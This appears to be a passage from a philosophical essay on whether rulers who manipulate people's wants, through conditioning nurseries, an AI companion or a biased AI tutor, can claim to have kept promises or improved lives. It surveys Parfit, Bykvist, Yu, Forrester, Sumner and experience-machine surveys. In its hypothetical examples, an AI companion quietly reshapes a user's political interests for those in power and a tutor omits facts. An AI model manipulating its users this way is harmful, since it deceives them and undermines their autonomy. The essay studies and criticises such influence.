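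The hidden-influence account does count the nurses as manipulators, since the babies have no idea what the nurses are doing. But babies have no idea what anyone is doing, so the account would also count people who sing them to sleep. Klenk accepts that his own account has a similar problem. Parents often use whatever method will get a coat on a young child, because the child doesn't yet grasp reasons, so they count as manipulators too. Klenk suspects that this kind of manipulation is often permissible. On his account, then, the nurses manipulate the babies, but we need another argument to show that they do anything worse than the parents.

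On the trickery account, we can condemn the nurses without condemning most parents. The account requires only that the nurses instilled an attitude that is faulty in itself, even if they removed no earlier want. But to call the attitude faulty, we must claim that people ought to care who governs them, and the rulers will deny this. They might say that caring about politics is the fault, like caring too much about football.

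Carroll and colleagues' test for harm is also hard to apply here. To know whether a child would have been better off without the nursery, we have to decide what upbringing she would have had instead. Her parents might have raised her to love politics or to fear it, or they might never have mentioned it. Carroll and colleagues find the same difficulty with recommendation algorithms, where the alternative could be a random feed, a chronological feed, a competitor's algorithm, or no platform at all. But an adult at least has earlier wants that a researcher can record, while the babies, like Huxley's Deltas, have none.

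Philosophers of free will use "manipulation" in another way, to mean programming most or all of someone's mind, which they usually think takes away the victim's free will. The nursery is much more like this than like anything Irving does to Tonya, although the nurses program only one attitude. We may not need to settle whether the word applies. Anne Barnhill, who works on manipulation, suggests that it is often more useful to identify the particular feature people object to. Here, the nurses settle a question for the convenience of the people in power before the child can ask it, which is a reason to object to the nursery whether or not we call it manipulation.

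### Whether meeting a manipulated want keeps a promise

Suppose the rulers have manipulated Ruth, on whichever account seems best, into wanting the nightly show instead of a say. They put on the show and say that they have kept their promise to satisfy her wants. The argument against them goes like this:

1. Wants that people acquire through manipulation lack authority.
2. Rulers keep a welfare guarantee only by meeting wants that have authority.
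3. So rulers do not keep a welfare guarantee by meeting manipulated wants.

A want has authority, in this sense, if other people should treat it as the person's own view of what she would like in her life.

Medical ethics supports the first premise. Medical ethicists widely hold that manipulation makes consent invalid, so a surgeon who manipulates a patient into agreeing to an operation doesn't have permission to operate. It would be strange if a ruler could still release himself from a promise by manipulating the person he made it to. Sunstein's *Fifty Shades of Manipulation* adds an argument from welfare. We normally defer to people's choices because they know what is good for them, but a manipulated choice may promote the manipulator's welfare instead.

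But some wants produced by manipulation seem respectable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a teacher who manipulates a student into taking a class that opens up new careers for her. Suppose the class was chemistry, and ten years later she is a chemist. It would be silly to tell her that her wish for a better laboratory doesn't count because her teacher manipulated her. Sarah Buss makes a similar point about romantic love, which often begins with a good deal of behaviour we could call manipulative.

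So the first premise needs a limit. Perhaps a manipulated want lacks authority until the person has had a fair chance to examine it and has kept it for reasons of her own. This is close to the philosopher L. W. Sumner's requirement that satisfaction be informed and autonomous before it counts towards well-being. The chemist has had that chance, but Ruth hasn't if the people who gave her the want for the show still run her news and her companion.

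The second premise is easier to accept. If a builder promises a customer whatever kitchen she wants, then hypnotises her into wanting the ugly one left over in his warehouse, he hasn't kept his promise by installing it. Promises would be of little use if people could keep them by manipulating what the other person wants. But the premise applies only to promises to give people what they want. Rulers who had promised only that everyone would feel good could keep that promise by manipulating people's wants or by drugging them with soma.

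The argument also doesn't cover rulers who remove a want without creating another, because it excludes only wants that manipulation has created. Ruth would then have all 3 things she wants, and none of those wants would come from manipulation. To fix this, we have to count a want she lost through manipulation as if she still had it, which leaves her with 3 of 4 wants met. That seems fair, since a debtor who gets his creditor to forget a loan still owes the money.

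It doesn't help a child from the nursery, though, because she never lost a want that could be restored. Like someone whose rulers hid the alternatives from her, she has to base her complaint on what she would otherwise have wanted, or on the claim that having a say is good for people whether they want it or not.

### The objection that all wants come from others

Ruth's rulers could reply that she didn't invent her want for a say in government. She got it from a history teacher, who got it from somebody else. If a want loses its authority because it has outside causes, then no want has authority, and nobody could ever keep a promise to satisfy people's wants. The rulers could then ask why their influence should count for less than the teacher's.

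The reply gets the causes right but misstates the argument, which is that manipulation takes away a want's authority, not that outside causes in general do. The history teacher, for example, may have told Ruth what happened and let her draw her own conclusions. The rulers might then say that much influence is nonrational and unavoidable, so they may as well choose it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers this with a story about a crowded subway car where passengers can't help bumping into one another. A man on his way to a job interview uses the crowd as cover to bump a rival out of the door just as it closes. He isn't excused just because some bumping was inevitable.

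The story is a good reply to people who use accidental influence as an excuse, but it doesn't cover every way people shape each other's wants. Parents and teachers shape children's wants on purpose, and Carroll and colleagues point out that an AI system for teaching mathematics would be useless if it didn't influence its students. People can also ask to be influenced, as when someone wants a recommendation algorithm to get her interested in mathematics.

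Parents even shape wants for their own convenience. A father who can't afford toys may teach his daughter to love the library, which is uncomfortably similar to what the rulers do to Ruth. Few people would blame him. One difference is that he doesn't have the money for toys, whereas the rulers could give Ruth a say but refuse to. Another is that his daughter has friends, grandparents and teachers who want other things for her, and in ten years she will leave home. If he kept her indoors, chose all her books and never let her leave, most people would think much worse of him, even if he used the same methods to get her to like reading.

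### Four tests

This suggests looking at the conditions in which people shape wants, as well as their methods. Openness is the most familiar condition. Sunstein's *Manipulation-Free Nudging, 2* (2025) argues that it is hard to raise a convincing ethical objection to a nudge, a small change in how someone presents a choice, if it has legitimate ends, is fully transparent and is subject to public scrutiny. The tutor would fail this test unless its makers published what they left out and why.

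But openness isn't enough, which may be why Sunstein also asks for legitimate ends. In *Brave New World*, the Director proudly shows visiting students around the conditioning rooms. Knowing about an influence doesn't always weaken it. Klenk describes a marketing expert who starts seeing adverts for baby products as she approaches thirty. She knows why she is seeing them, but she still begins to doubt her decision not to have children. Public scrutiny is also of limited use when the public can't make the rulers stop.

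Reversibility would let people undo a change that they regret, but someone who no longer cares about politics is unlikely to ask for her interest back. Rulers could address this by making the change temporary. If Tom's conditioning wore off every January, and he could spend a month caring about politics again before deciding whether to renew it, his yearly signature would be far better evidence than his first one. The test also fails some good influences, such as learning to read, which nobody can undo. It doesn't help with the nursery children either, because they have no earlier state to return to.

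Carroll and colleagues discuss asking people which changes they would welcome, then asking again after a change whether they approve of it. The first answer is valuable because the person giving it hasn't yet been influenced. The second is weaker evidence, even if she learns exactly what caused her new want, because the influence may also have shaped the standards by which she judges it. A pupil's gratitude is weak evidence for a school for the same reason. If Ruth found out what her companion had been doing and was furious, that would be strong evidence against it, but her approval would be much weaker evidence in its favor.

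Testing for access to rival sources avoids this problem, because it doesn't require people who may already have changed to judge their own case. If Daniel had a second tutor whose makers wanted him to vote, the first tutor's omissions would do much less damage. Even a child from the nursery might get over her unease if she later went to a school full of people who argued about politics. Access doesn't guarantee anything, since Ruth could have a library full of rival opinions and never open a book. The sources also have to be outside the rulers' control, because ten tutors with one owner could all leave out the same facts. So rulers who run the media, the companions and the schools can't pass this test without giving up some of that control.

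## Whether satisfying a manufactured want makes a life better

Manipulating someone is often wrong, but it can leave her better off, as it did the student whose teacher manipulated her into studying chemistry. Suppose the rulers get Ruth to want the nightly show instead of a say in government, and the show goes out every night. We can think they wronged her and still ask whether her life goes better now than when she wanted a say and couldn't have one.

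This question seems hardest for desire-satisfaction theory, because the theory makes Ruth's well-being depend on her wants, which her rulers now choose. The philosopher Chris Heathwood notes in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* that on the simplest version, an unmet want is also bad in itself for a person, and that most defenders of the theory give stronger wants more weight.

### Keeping score

*The Problem of Defective Desires* (Heathwood 2005) calculates a person's well-being by adding the strength of each satisfied want and subtracting the strength of each unsatisfied one. Only things that the person wants for their own sake count. Someone who turns on the CD player just to hear the Pixies gains nothing extra when the player comes on. Likewise, if Ruth wanted a say only to protect her food and medicine, that want would not count, so we assume that she also wants a say for its own sake.

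Her four wants are equally strong, so we can give each a strength of 1. With three met and one unmet, she starts at 3 − 1 = 2.

Christoph Fehige scores wants differently. In a paper in Fehige and Wessels's collection *Preferences* (1998), he holds that having a want and satisfying it is exactly as good as never having had the want, a view he calls antifrustrationism. On this view, making a friend thirsty so that you can pour him a drink does him no good. Only unmet wants affect the score, so Ruth starts at −1 and can never score above 0.

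| What the rulers do | Met minus unmet | Unmet only | Met minus unmet, original wants only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | −1 | 2 |
| Grant the say | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Remove the want | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Replace it with the show | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Add the show | 3 | −1 | 2 |

The last column ignores any want that the rulers created and keeps counting any that they removed.

In the other two columns, replacing Ruth's want scores the same as meeting it. If her want for a say has strength *s*, granting it turns −*s* into +*s*, a gain of 2*s*. Replacing it with a met want of strength *t* removes the −*s* and adds *t*, a gain of *s* + *t*. The gains are equal when the new want is as strong as the old one. If the rulers can make Ruth want the show more than she wanted a say, replacement scores higher. Under Fehige's rule, meeting the want and replacing it both gain *s*, however strong the new want is.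 Neither calculation takes into account who chose the want or why.

Adding wants scores low in the table, but the rulers can add as many as they like. Two easy wants bring Ruth level with a Ruth who has a say, and sixteen bring her to 19 − 1 = 18. Under Fehige's rule she stays at −1 however many wants they add, but removing her want for a say gets the same perfect score as holding elections. So rulers who had to maximise the total would teach people to want hundreds of trivial things, while rulers under Fehige's rule would teach them to want very little.

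Fears may be the easiest wants to add. A government could teach everyone to dread an invasion by a country with no army, then claim credit every day that nobody invaded. *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* (Bykvist, 2007) offers an answer. Bykvist dislikes having a headache but feels neutral about not having one, so giving himself a want to be free of headaches and then satisfying it would not improve his life. If only things that people feel positively about can make their lives good, the government gets no credit for the absence of an invasion. This answer doesn't apply to the show, because Ruth likes it.

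### Parfit's addict

Derek Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, an appendix to *Reasons and Persons*, imagines adding wants on a much larger scale. He offers to inject you with an addictive drug that will make you wake every morning with an extremely strong want for another injection. Neither the want nor the injection is pleasant or painful, but if you go without for an hour you will be in great pain. He promises you ample supplies for life.

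You would probably prefer not to become an addict, and you would probably always regret it. But these feelings might be mild, since the only inconvenience is having to carry the drug around. If you mind the addiction with a strength of 5 and want each morning's injection with a strength of 50, every day adds 45 to your total, which implies that Parfit has benefited you greatly by making you an addict. He finds this implausible, and it is hard to disagree.

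Parfit shows that a want-based theory of well-being can't be repaired by ignoring wants that a person would prefer not to have. Someone in great pain strongly wants it to stop, and she would prefer not to have that want. If it didn't count, the theory would imply that great pain couldn't be bad for her.

So Parfit suggests counting only global preferences, those about a whole life or a whole part of one. You would prefer a life without the addiction, both before and after the first injection. The want you have each morning then doesn't count, because you had already taken those mornings into account when you decided what sort of life you wanted.

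Parfit gives a second reason not to judge a life by adding up its satisfied wants. He compares fifty wonderful years, full of love and achievement, with an endless life that is always only just worth living, with a few small pleasures each day. If we add up satisfied wants, the endless life eventually overtakes the short one. Parfit doesn't believe the endless life would be better, and he thinks he would probably prefer the fifty years whichever life he led.

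This seems to help Ruth. Her want for tonight's episode is like the addict's want for today's injection. If we had asked her at the start which life she preferred as a whole, she would have chosen the one with a say, even if the other offered sixteen more shows.

But Parfit's addict regrets his addiction, whereas rulers who can make Ruth want a television show can presumably also make her approve of a life spent watching it. Huxley's Betas already have a global preference of this kind, since they are glad to be Betas. If Parfit's drug also made addicts proud of their addiction, you would dread becoming an addict beforehand and be proud of it afterwards, so your global preferences would conflict.

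Parfit discusses such conflicts in a gentler example. He can go to a party or stay at home and read *King Lear*, and he would not regret either choice. If his lack of regret proved that he had chosen the better evening, each evening would be better than the other, which is impossible. He instead compares how glad he would be in each case. If he would be mildly glad to have gone to the party and very glad to have read the play, the play gives him the better evening.

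Parfit points out that, on his test, someone who is glad of her actual life from beginning to end might still have had a better one. Ruth's contentment with the show therefore doesn't settle whether it is better for her than a vote, because we also need to know how glad she would have been with a vote. But many people who have a vote are only mildly glad of it, so if the rulers can make Ruth love her evenings, she may well be gladder with the show than she would have been with a vote.

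Parfit's approach also has a consequence for political wants, because it may exclude wants that aren't about one's own life. He imagines meeting a stranger with a disease, strongly wanting him to recover, and never seeing him again. Parfit thinks it implausible that the stranger's recovery would make Parfit's own life go better, so he considers counting only wants about one's own life. Under this rule, if an exile wants her children to do well and an avalanche kills one of them without her knowing, her life goes no worse. But it does go worse if her children fail because of mistakes she made in raising them, since she wanted to be a good parent.

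Ruth's want to have a say herself seems to be about her own life. But suppose her brother doesn't care about voting and wants the country to be a democracy for everyone's sake. His want is more like the wish for the stranger's recovery, so on this version of the theory, rulers could abolish elections without reducing his well-being, even if they didn't change what he wants.

### Prudential neutrality

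The theory that satisfying a person's wants makes her life better seems to imply that a prudent person, meaning one who acts in her own interests, should not care whether she gets what she wants or comes to want what she has. Philosophers call this the problem of prudential neutrality, and it arises even when no ruler is involved.

The philosopher Dale Dorsey gives the example of a pilot called Faith, who has long wanted to be an astronaut and has only one last set of tests to take. She could instead take a pill that would permanently make her want to be a pilot on Earth, which she already is. In *Hidden Desires*, Yu (2022) adds the assumptions that the new want would be exactly as strong as the old one and that Faith would pass the tests. Either choice would then leave her with one satisfied want of the same strength, but most people think she should take the tests.

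Yu reports that Dorsey replies by separating how well a life goes from what a person has reason to choose. Each of us has a ranked list of things that would be good for us, which on this theory are the things we want. Faith's reasons come from her present list, which includes being an astronaut but not being a pilot. The pill would only add a new item to the list, and Dorsey thinks self-interest gives us no reason for or against changing the list.

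Yu thinks this goes too far. Someone who prefers Japanese food but has never tried Burmese food has some reason to try it if he would love it far more. A man with no musical talent who wants to be a violinist has a reason to change his ambition to engineering if he would be good at it and happy doing it. And it would be odd to say that someone who is miserable about his height, which he can't change, has no self-interested reason to stop minding it.

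Even if Dorsey is right about reasons, his reply doesn't show that Ruth's rulers have failed to give her a good life. He agrees that Faith's well-being is the same either way, and Ruth's would be too. He can say that before the change, Ruth had a reason to want elections and none to want the show her rulers offer instead. But once they have changed her wants to include the show and not a say, she has a reason to want the show and none to want elections.

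Yu tries to break the tie instead. He suggests that when we read about Faith, we assume she has wants that the story leaves out. She probably wants to keep the ambitions that make her who she is, much as a lifelong Red Sox fan wants to go on being one. She probably doesn't want to change her mind by artificial means, and she wants a meaningful life, in which she works towards a goal and reaches it. Becoming an astronaut satisfies these wants, and taking the pill frustrates them.

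Yu works through an example with a single hidden want. Suppose Faith wants to be an astronaut with a strength of 5, and wants to keep that ambition with a strength of 3. If she takes the tests she gets 5 + 3 = 8, and if she takes the pill she gets 5 − 3 = 2. If the pill also gives her a counter-desire of strength 3 to have got rid of her old ambition, its total rises to 5 − 3 + 3 = 5, which is still less than 8. But if the counter-desire has a strength of 6, the total is 5 − 3 + 6 = 8, and Faith should be indifferent again. Yu admits this and accepts it as a minor drawback. He adds that Faith might still have other reasons to refuse the pill, such as self-respect.

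The problem looks worse when someone else designs the pill. Yu also has the pill remove Faith's want to be an astronaut, so going without that doesn't make her worse off, but he still counts her hidden want as unmet. A more thorough pill would remove the hidden want too. Then the pilot scores 5, and a counter-desire of only 3 makes it a tie. Rulers could do this to Ruth by first teaching her that clinging to old opinions is childish.

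They might not even need to. Yu thinks we are disturbed when a drug changes our tastes, but don't mind when we come to like classical music because our friends keep playing it. An AI companion that changes Ruth's interests over three years of friendly conversation is much more like the friends than the drug, so it might never trigger her wish not to be changed artificially.

Yu is surely right that indifference is sometimes correct. If a small child wants chocolate ice cream but could just as easily come to want vanilla and get that, it doesn't matter which happens. He thinks we resist saying the same about Faith only because we can't really imagine her without hidden wants. That may be true of Faith, but a nursery that shapes babies' wants could produce people who really have no hidden wants about politics, and to them losing a say would matter as little as the flavour of the ice cream.

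### The desire machine

In *The desire machine*, Paul Forrester (2024) imagines an extreme case, a machine that performs minor brain surgery on you so that you want everything that actually happens. He compares it with Robert Nozick's experience machine, which gives people simulations of whatever they would like to experience. Nozick's machine is a problem for hedonism because people inside it feel pleasure although nothing they care about is real. Forrester's machine leaves you in the real world with all your wants actually met, but you lose any motive to change anything and sink into lethargy.

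Forrester thinks you would clearly be worse off, but on the simple theory your score would be the highest possible. The machine would be even more convenient for Ruth's rulers than the show. Her want for the show is for something in particular, which they have to provide. If they put her through the machine and then halved her food, she would want only half as much, and her score would stay perfect.

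Forrester says the trouble begins when we ask, reasonably, whether to judge a change in someone's wants by her earlier wants or her later ones. If we use the earlier wants, nearly every change looks like a mistake, because a person who stops wanting something usually stops trying to get it. By that standard, we should all have kept the wants we had as children. If we use the later wants, easily satisfied wants seem better, such as wanting to take up woodworking instead of going to Mars. But then it is best to want whatever already happens, which leads directly to the machine.

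One reply is that people should change their wants only in ways that fit with their other wants, and the machine's changes are too sudden for that. *The Desire Machine* raises several objections. Our adult wants are hardly a coherent development of what we wanted at five, yet there is nothing wrong with them. Having no wants at all is perfectly coherent. Stalin's wish to send his enemies to Siberia fitted well with his other wishes. Most importantly here, a coherence requirement could at best show that you shouldn't enter the machine, and a person who had spent her whole life in it would still count as living very well. A rule against sudden changes would also be less of an obstacle to rulers who reshape wants slowly.

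Forrester prefers to say that wants, like fears, can be fitting or unfitting. It is fitting to fear something that could hurt you and to want something that is worth wanting. On his view, the more fitting a want is, the more satisfying it adds to your well-being. After the machine, you would want every injustice in the world, but satisfying those wants would do you little or no good. He accepts that this means giving up the idea that a person's wants alone determine what is good for her.

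This weighting breaks the tie between a say and a show, provided a say is more worth wanting. If we weight the show at a quarter, Ruth gets 3¼ for it and 4 for a say. But she got only 3 when she wanted a say and couldn't have it, even if we subtract nothing for the unmet want. So the rulers have still made her life slightly better than if they had left her alone. A low weight can make a manufactured want nearly worthless but not harmful. The machine in Forrester's story does harm because it also makes people give up their projects, but Ruth might keep all of hers.

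### Counting only the wants she started with

In the last column of the table, Ruth is better off only if the rulers give her a vote. Her old want still counts as unmet after they remove it, and her new want for the show doesn't count, so otherwise she stays at 2.

The essay *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* defends something close to this, which it calls preference-affecting views. On these views we have reason to satisfy people's preferences, but no reason to create preferences just to satisfy them. The essay adapts an example by the philosopher Richard Arneson, in which he is happily married and devoted to his friends, philosophy and mountain biking. A pill would make him abandon all of these and spend his days reading about science. He would be more satisfied over his lifetime, but he doesn't want to take the pill. According to the essay, taking it could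 be worse for him, because the extra satisfaction counts in its favour only relative to attitudes that the pill would create.

The example assumes that the gains outweigh everything Arneson loses, including any hidden wants and any preference about his life as a whole. If new wants count on the same terms as old ones, a large enough gain can outweigh his objection, however strong it is. This is a serious problem for Parfit's and Yu's replies when the pill's makers can choose the size of the gain.

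But counting only the original wants also has problems. On this rule, the climber who lost the use of his legs now sails and coaches a team, but none of that makes up for the mountains he no longer thinks about. A child whose parents read to her until she loved books would gain nothing from the books. The man who came to terms with his height would count as no better off than before.

The rule could allow for this by giving new wants less weight, or by counting them only when the gain is large enough. The essay mentions a compromise of this kind but rejects it because it still imposes something on people that they don't want. Skilled rulers could also satisfy such a rule by producing a large enough gain.

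The rule also requires original wants, which a child raised in the nursery doesn't have. If we count the wants she has now, they are all satisfied. If we count the wants she would have had otherwise, we again have to choose an upbringing to compare hers with, and the rulers will suggest one that suits them.

### Asking the person who lives the life

Perhaps we should accept that contented people live well. If Ruth loves the show, it seems presumptuous to tell her that it does her no good because of how she came to love it. Heathwood argues similarly about advertising. He imagines wanting a vacuum cleaner that cuts hair, purely because he watched too many late-night infomercials. He points out that people often stop wanting such things as soon as they arrive, and he counts a want as met only if the person still has it when she gets what she wanted. But if he stays pleased with the gadget after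 it arrives, he thinks it has made him better off. In his view, a want isn't bad just because an objectionable process produced it.

He can still object to the deal as a whole. A gadget that pleases its owner may have been a bad purchase if he couldn't afford it. Likewise, losing her interest in politics might be bad for Ruth if the rulers later cut off her medicine and she never thinks to protest. But if they keep supplying it, this objection no longer applies.

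In *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, Heathwood distinguishes between merely acting to get something and being genuinely attracted to it. If only genuine attraction counts, Parfit's addict may gain nothing from his injections, because they don't appeal to him. But the show Ruth looks forward to all day would still count, because it genuinely attracts her.

Bykvist offers the best argument for taking the contented person's side. Suppose you know that if you marry, you will adopt very high standards for marriage and wish you were single, and that if you stay single, you will wish you had married. You can't use your preferences to decide which life is better, because they change with the life you lead. For each life you might lead, Bykvist scores your attitude towards that life and towards the alternative. The score is positive if you favour a life, negative if you disfavour it, and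 zero if you don't care either way.

| | Attitude to life A | Attitude to life B |
|---|---|---|
| If you lead A | 0 | −2 |
| If you lead B | 8 | 6 |

If you would prefer life A to life B whichever one you led, A seems better for you. But if you would be indifferent to A while leading A, and would favour B while leading B, it seems that B is good for you and A isn't. The principles behind these two judgments both sound right, but they contradict each other.

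Bykvist gives up the claim about preferences. He says you find out which life is better by comparing how you would feel about each life while living it. You would feel 0 about A and 6 about B, so B is better. He treats how you would have felt about a life if you had never led it as irrelevant.

If A is a life in which Ruth has a say and B is a life in which she has the show, then on these numbers she lives better in B, even though she would rather have had a say all along. The case is easier still if Ruth is fully contented and doesn't even miss having a say. In another of Bykvist's examples, a person would detest both of two lives if she led one of them, and love both if she led the other. He thinks it is absurd to call the two lives equally good. If he is right, the free Ruth's horror at a life of television does not make the life of the Ruth who loves it any worse.

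He has good arguments for ignoring the horror. We can always imagine a Ruth who would hate a given life and another who would love it just as much, so counting every possible attitude doesn't help us rank lives. If we count only the attitudes she would have in lives open to her, then a third possible life could change the ranking of the first two, merely because of how she would feel about them if she led it. More information doesn't settle the conflict either, because two equally well-informed Ruths could still have different ideals.

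Bykvist's view also explains why it is reasonable to think the climber is doing well. It applies to people with no earlier wants, whom neither Yu's reply nor the original-wants rule can cover. To judge a nursery child's life, we would ask how she feels about it while she lives it. Outsiders who pity her are reporting how they would feel in her place, with their own upbringing.

However, he rejects the view that a person's actual preferences decide everything, because then whichever life she ended up with might be best simply because she ended up with it. On his view, the rulers would have to show that Ruth favours her life more than she would have favoured a life with a say. Resignation wouldn't be enough, since someone who has merely stopped minding her situation neither favours nor disfavours it. If she would have loved public life, the life with the show may be worse for her.

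The numbers also have to be comparable across different versions of the same person. Bykvist argues that they can be, since we already make comparisons like "Jane loves John more than Jake loves Kath". But this makes strength of feeling decisive, so a life in which rulers had adjusted a person's feelings would have an advantage over any life in which nobody had.

Two of Bykvist's simplifying assumptions matter a great deal here. First, he assumes that a person's attitudes stay the same throughout her life, so he doesn't deal with Ruth, who changes at forty. He says that his theory leaves open how to treat conflicts over time, and the creation and satisfaction of new wants. Second, to accommodate theories that exclude some wants, he assumes that all the attitudes in his model are "laundered", meaning that they are rational, autonomous, authentic and about the person's own life.

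A child from the nursery meets the first assumption better than Ruth does, because her feelings about politics never change. But she probably fails the second if the nurses fixed those feelings before she could examine them. Dropping the second assumption would let her contentment count in full, as Heathwood would want, but if we kept it, we could not use Bykvist's comparison to judge whether her life is good or bad, even if she enjoyed nearly every day of it.

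## Pleasure, authentic happiness and goods that do not depend on wanting

A hedonist would count the nursery child's contentment in full, however she came by it. Suppose the child, Mina, is now thirty. Politics still bores her and makes her uneasy, as the nurses who conditioned her intended. She has a comfortable flat, good doctors and old friends, and she sings in a choir. If she enjoys most of her days, hedonism implies that she is living well.

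This is the best case for the rulers, and Mond makes a version of it in *Brave New World*. Anyone who thinks that Mina lives badly has to explain how something that happened in a nursery thirty years ago makes an evening with her choir less good for her. She really does enjoy the singing, which has nothing to do with politics.

Hedonism also avoids the odd results that come from counting wants. On this view, teaching Ruth to want sixteen more shows helps her only if she enjoys them, and removing a want helps her only if she feels better afterwards.

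### Pleasure or silence

A hedonist should still ask the rulers whether people are enjoying themselves or have merely stopped complaining. Suppose Ruth has four pleasant hours a day and one miserable hour, when she thinks about how the government treats her. If all the hours are equally intense, her day scores 4 − 1 = 3. Conditioning that removes only the misery raises her score to 4, but if it also makes each pleasant hour half as pleasant, her score falls to 2. She stops complaining either way, so her rulers could easily miss the difference.

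Hawkins (2008), in *Well-Being, Autonomy, and the Horizon Problem*, discusses a passage in which the economist Amartya Sen describes beggars, landless labourers and dominated housewives who take pleasure in small mercies and suppress intense suffering so that they can carry on. Sen thinks it would be a serious mistake to treat their losses as small because they have learned to cope. A hedonist can agree as long as the suffering remains. But if conditioning had worked so well that Mina had nothing to suppress, a hedonist would have no complaint about how she feels.

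### The experience machine

The most famous objection to hedonism is Robert Nozick's experience machine. In his 1989 version, you can spend the rest of your life connected to a machine that gives you any experience you like, such as that of writing a great poem or loving someone who loves you back. You will forget that you plugged in. Everyone else can plug in too, so nobody needs you to stay outside. Nozick thought we would refuse, partly because we want to do things and not just have the experience of doing them. If we are right to refuse, then how a life feels is not all that makes it go well, and hedonism is false.

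The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* treats the argument as an inference to the best explanation. Most people prefer reality, and the best explanation is supposed to be that reality is good for them in itself. Several philosophers have run surveys to test whether another explanation works better.

Felipe De Brigard suspected that people mostly want to keep the life they are used to. In 2010 he reversed the experience machine story and asked students, 24 for each version, to imagine learning that they had been in a machine all along and could now leave. Rowland (2017) reports in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* that 87% would stay if they were really prisoners in a maximum-security jail, and 50% would stay even if a millionaire's life in Monaco awaited them outside. In *Reality Doesn't Matter*, De Brigard (2025) still thinks that bias towards the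 status quo helps explain such choices, and points out that people find meaning in virtual worlds such as Second Life.

Reversing the story makes the machine the status quo, so the bias favours the machine instead. Dan Weijers tried to remove the bias altogether in *Nozick's Experience Machine Is Dead, Long Live the Experience Machine!* (2013). In Nozick's original story, 66 of 79 first-year students preferred reality, which leaves about 16% for the machine. Other students advised a stranger called Boris, who had unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, and had enjoyed the machine half far more. Of these, 54.5% said that Boris should choose the machine.

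That is a shift of about 40 percentage points. Weijers (2018), in *Experience Machine Experiments*, attributes 16 of them to removing irrelevant details from the story, 12 to choosing for a stranger, and 12 to having Boris already lived both inside and outside the machine. But he concluded that his improved story gives no strong evidence for or against hedonism.

Rowland noticed that Boris also has much more fun in the machine. Someone could think that reality is good for people and still advise him to plug in, because enough extra pleasure outweighs that good. So Rowland made the two lives equally happy, and this time 73 of 81 people chose reality.

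The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that Rowland didn't let people answer that the two lives were equally good. But Rowland did ask for reasons, and only one of the 73 people said it made no difference. A better objection is that people gave up no pleasure by choosing reality, so anyone even slightly unsure about hedonism should have chosen it. So Rowland's survey shows that most people give reality some weight, but it can't show how much.

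Much of that weight may come from other people. In a later survey by Weijers, 42% of 140 Americans thought they should accept a place in a machine that simulated improved versions of everyone they loved. The figure was 68% in another group of 101, who read that their family and friends had already gone into machines of their own. If people valued reality only for its own sake, it is hard to see why the absence of family and friends would make it so much less appealing.

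So the experience machine no longer looks like a decisive argument, but it still suggests that most people think contact with reality, especially with real friends and family, adds something to a life, even if many would give it up for enough pleasure. Their opinion is some evidence about what is good for us, but not proof.

Even if the argument fully succeeded, it would hardly apply to Mina, because her choir and friends are real and she has no false beliefs about them. Someone who would never plug into the machine could consistently think that Mina lives well. The argument applies better to Ruth, if she wrongly believes that her AI companion is fond of her, and to Daniel, whose tutor gave him a lopsided picture of the world.

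Other surveys come closer to Mina's case. When Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven replaced the machine with a pill that changes how people feel but not what they perceive, acceptance rose from 29% to 53%. Conditioning is more like the pill than the machine. But when Kelly Inglis asked people in China about a world in which every sentient being is connected to a machine that gives pure pleasure, only 5.3% called it a good future that we should try to achieve. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that respondents may have been judging whether such a world is morally good rather than whether each person in it lives well.

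De Brigard's results are also a problem for the rulers. If half his students would stay in a machine rather than move to Monaco, people may prefer whatever life they already know. Mina's rulers might offer her a life with a say in how she is ruled and report that she turned it down, but her refusal would be very weak evidence about which life is better for her.

### Happiness that is informed and one's own

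L. W. Sumner agrees with hedonists that nothing can make a person better off unless it enters her experience, but he thinks the experience has to meet further conditions. He identifies well-being with authentic happiness. He takes happiness to be a settled positive attitude towards one's life, which includes judging that it meets one's standards and feeling fulfilled by it. Happiness is authentic when it is informed and autonomous.

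In *What is it for a Life to go Well (or Badly)?*, Petersen (2008) explains the information condition with a standard example. A businessman dies believing that his family loves him and his town respects him, but his wife was unfaithful, his children were nice to him so they could borrow the car, and his partner was embezzling the firm's money. A hedonist must say that his life went very well. Sumner says that happiness counts only if learning more wouldn't change the person's assessment. So the businessman was doing well if he would still have called his life great after learning the truth, but not if he would have called it a farce.

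The autonomy condition is meant for people like Sen's labourers and housewives. Sumner thinks their satisfaction does not show how well they live, because they "never had the opportunity to form their own values at all" and their standards come from indoctrination or exploitation.

Petersen has a good counterexample to the information condition. A man points a toy gun at your head, counts to ten and walks away. You believe the gun is real and feel worse than you ever have. Your terror rests on a false belief, so Sumner's theory implies that those ten seconds were not bad for you, which is hard to accept. A defender could apply the condition only to happiness and let all misery count, but would then have to explain why a false belief disqualifies happiness and not misery.

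Still, Sumner's view deals fairly well with Ruth. If she would be furious to learn what her companion had been doing, she fails the information condition. If the companion has changed her standards too, she fails the autonomy condition.

### Testing Sumner's view on Mina

Suppose somebody tells Mina everything, including what the nurses did, why they did it, and how people live in countries where they choose their governments. She may well find the subject boring, as the nurses intended. If she does, the information doesn't change her view of her life, and she meets the first condition.

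Hawkins argues that information often fails in this way because people judge new facts by the values they already have. She imagines a wife who grew up believing that women should serve their husbands. The wife learns that she could be healthier and less lonely elsewhere, but such a life doesn't fit her idea of how a woman should live, so she doesn't think it would be better for her.

Learning where a value came from can sometimes lead a person to reject it. Hawkins describes the film *Water*, set among Hindu widows in the 1930s, who often had to live in poverty and beg. A young man tells one of them that the rules reflect no deep religious insight and that people invented them to save families the cost of feeding widows. She is shocked, and by the end she is trying to get a seven-year-old widow out of the home. Mina might react this way too, because the nurses never conditioned her to like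 being used. Careful rulers would have to condition people to like that as well.

The autonomy condition should catch what the information condition misses. Sumner doesn't commit to a theory of autonomy, but he thinks the philosopher John Christman's is the most promising. Roughly, Christman asks whether a person would have resisted acquiring a value if she had been able to reflect on how she was acquiring it.

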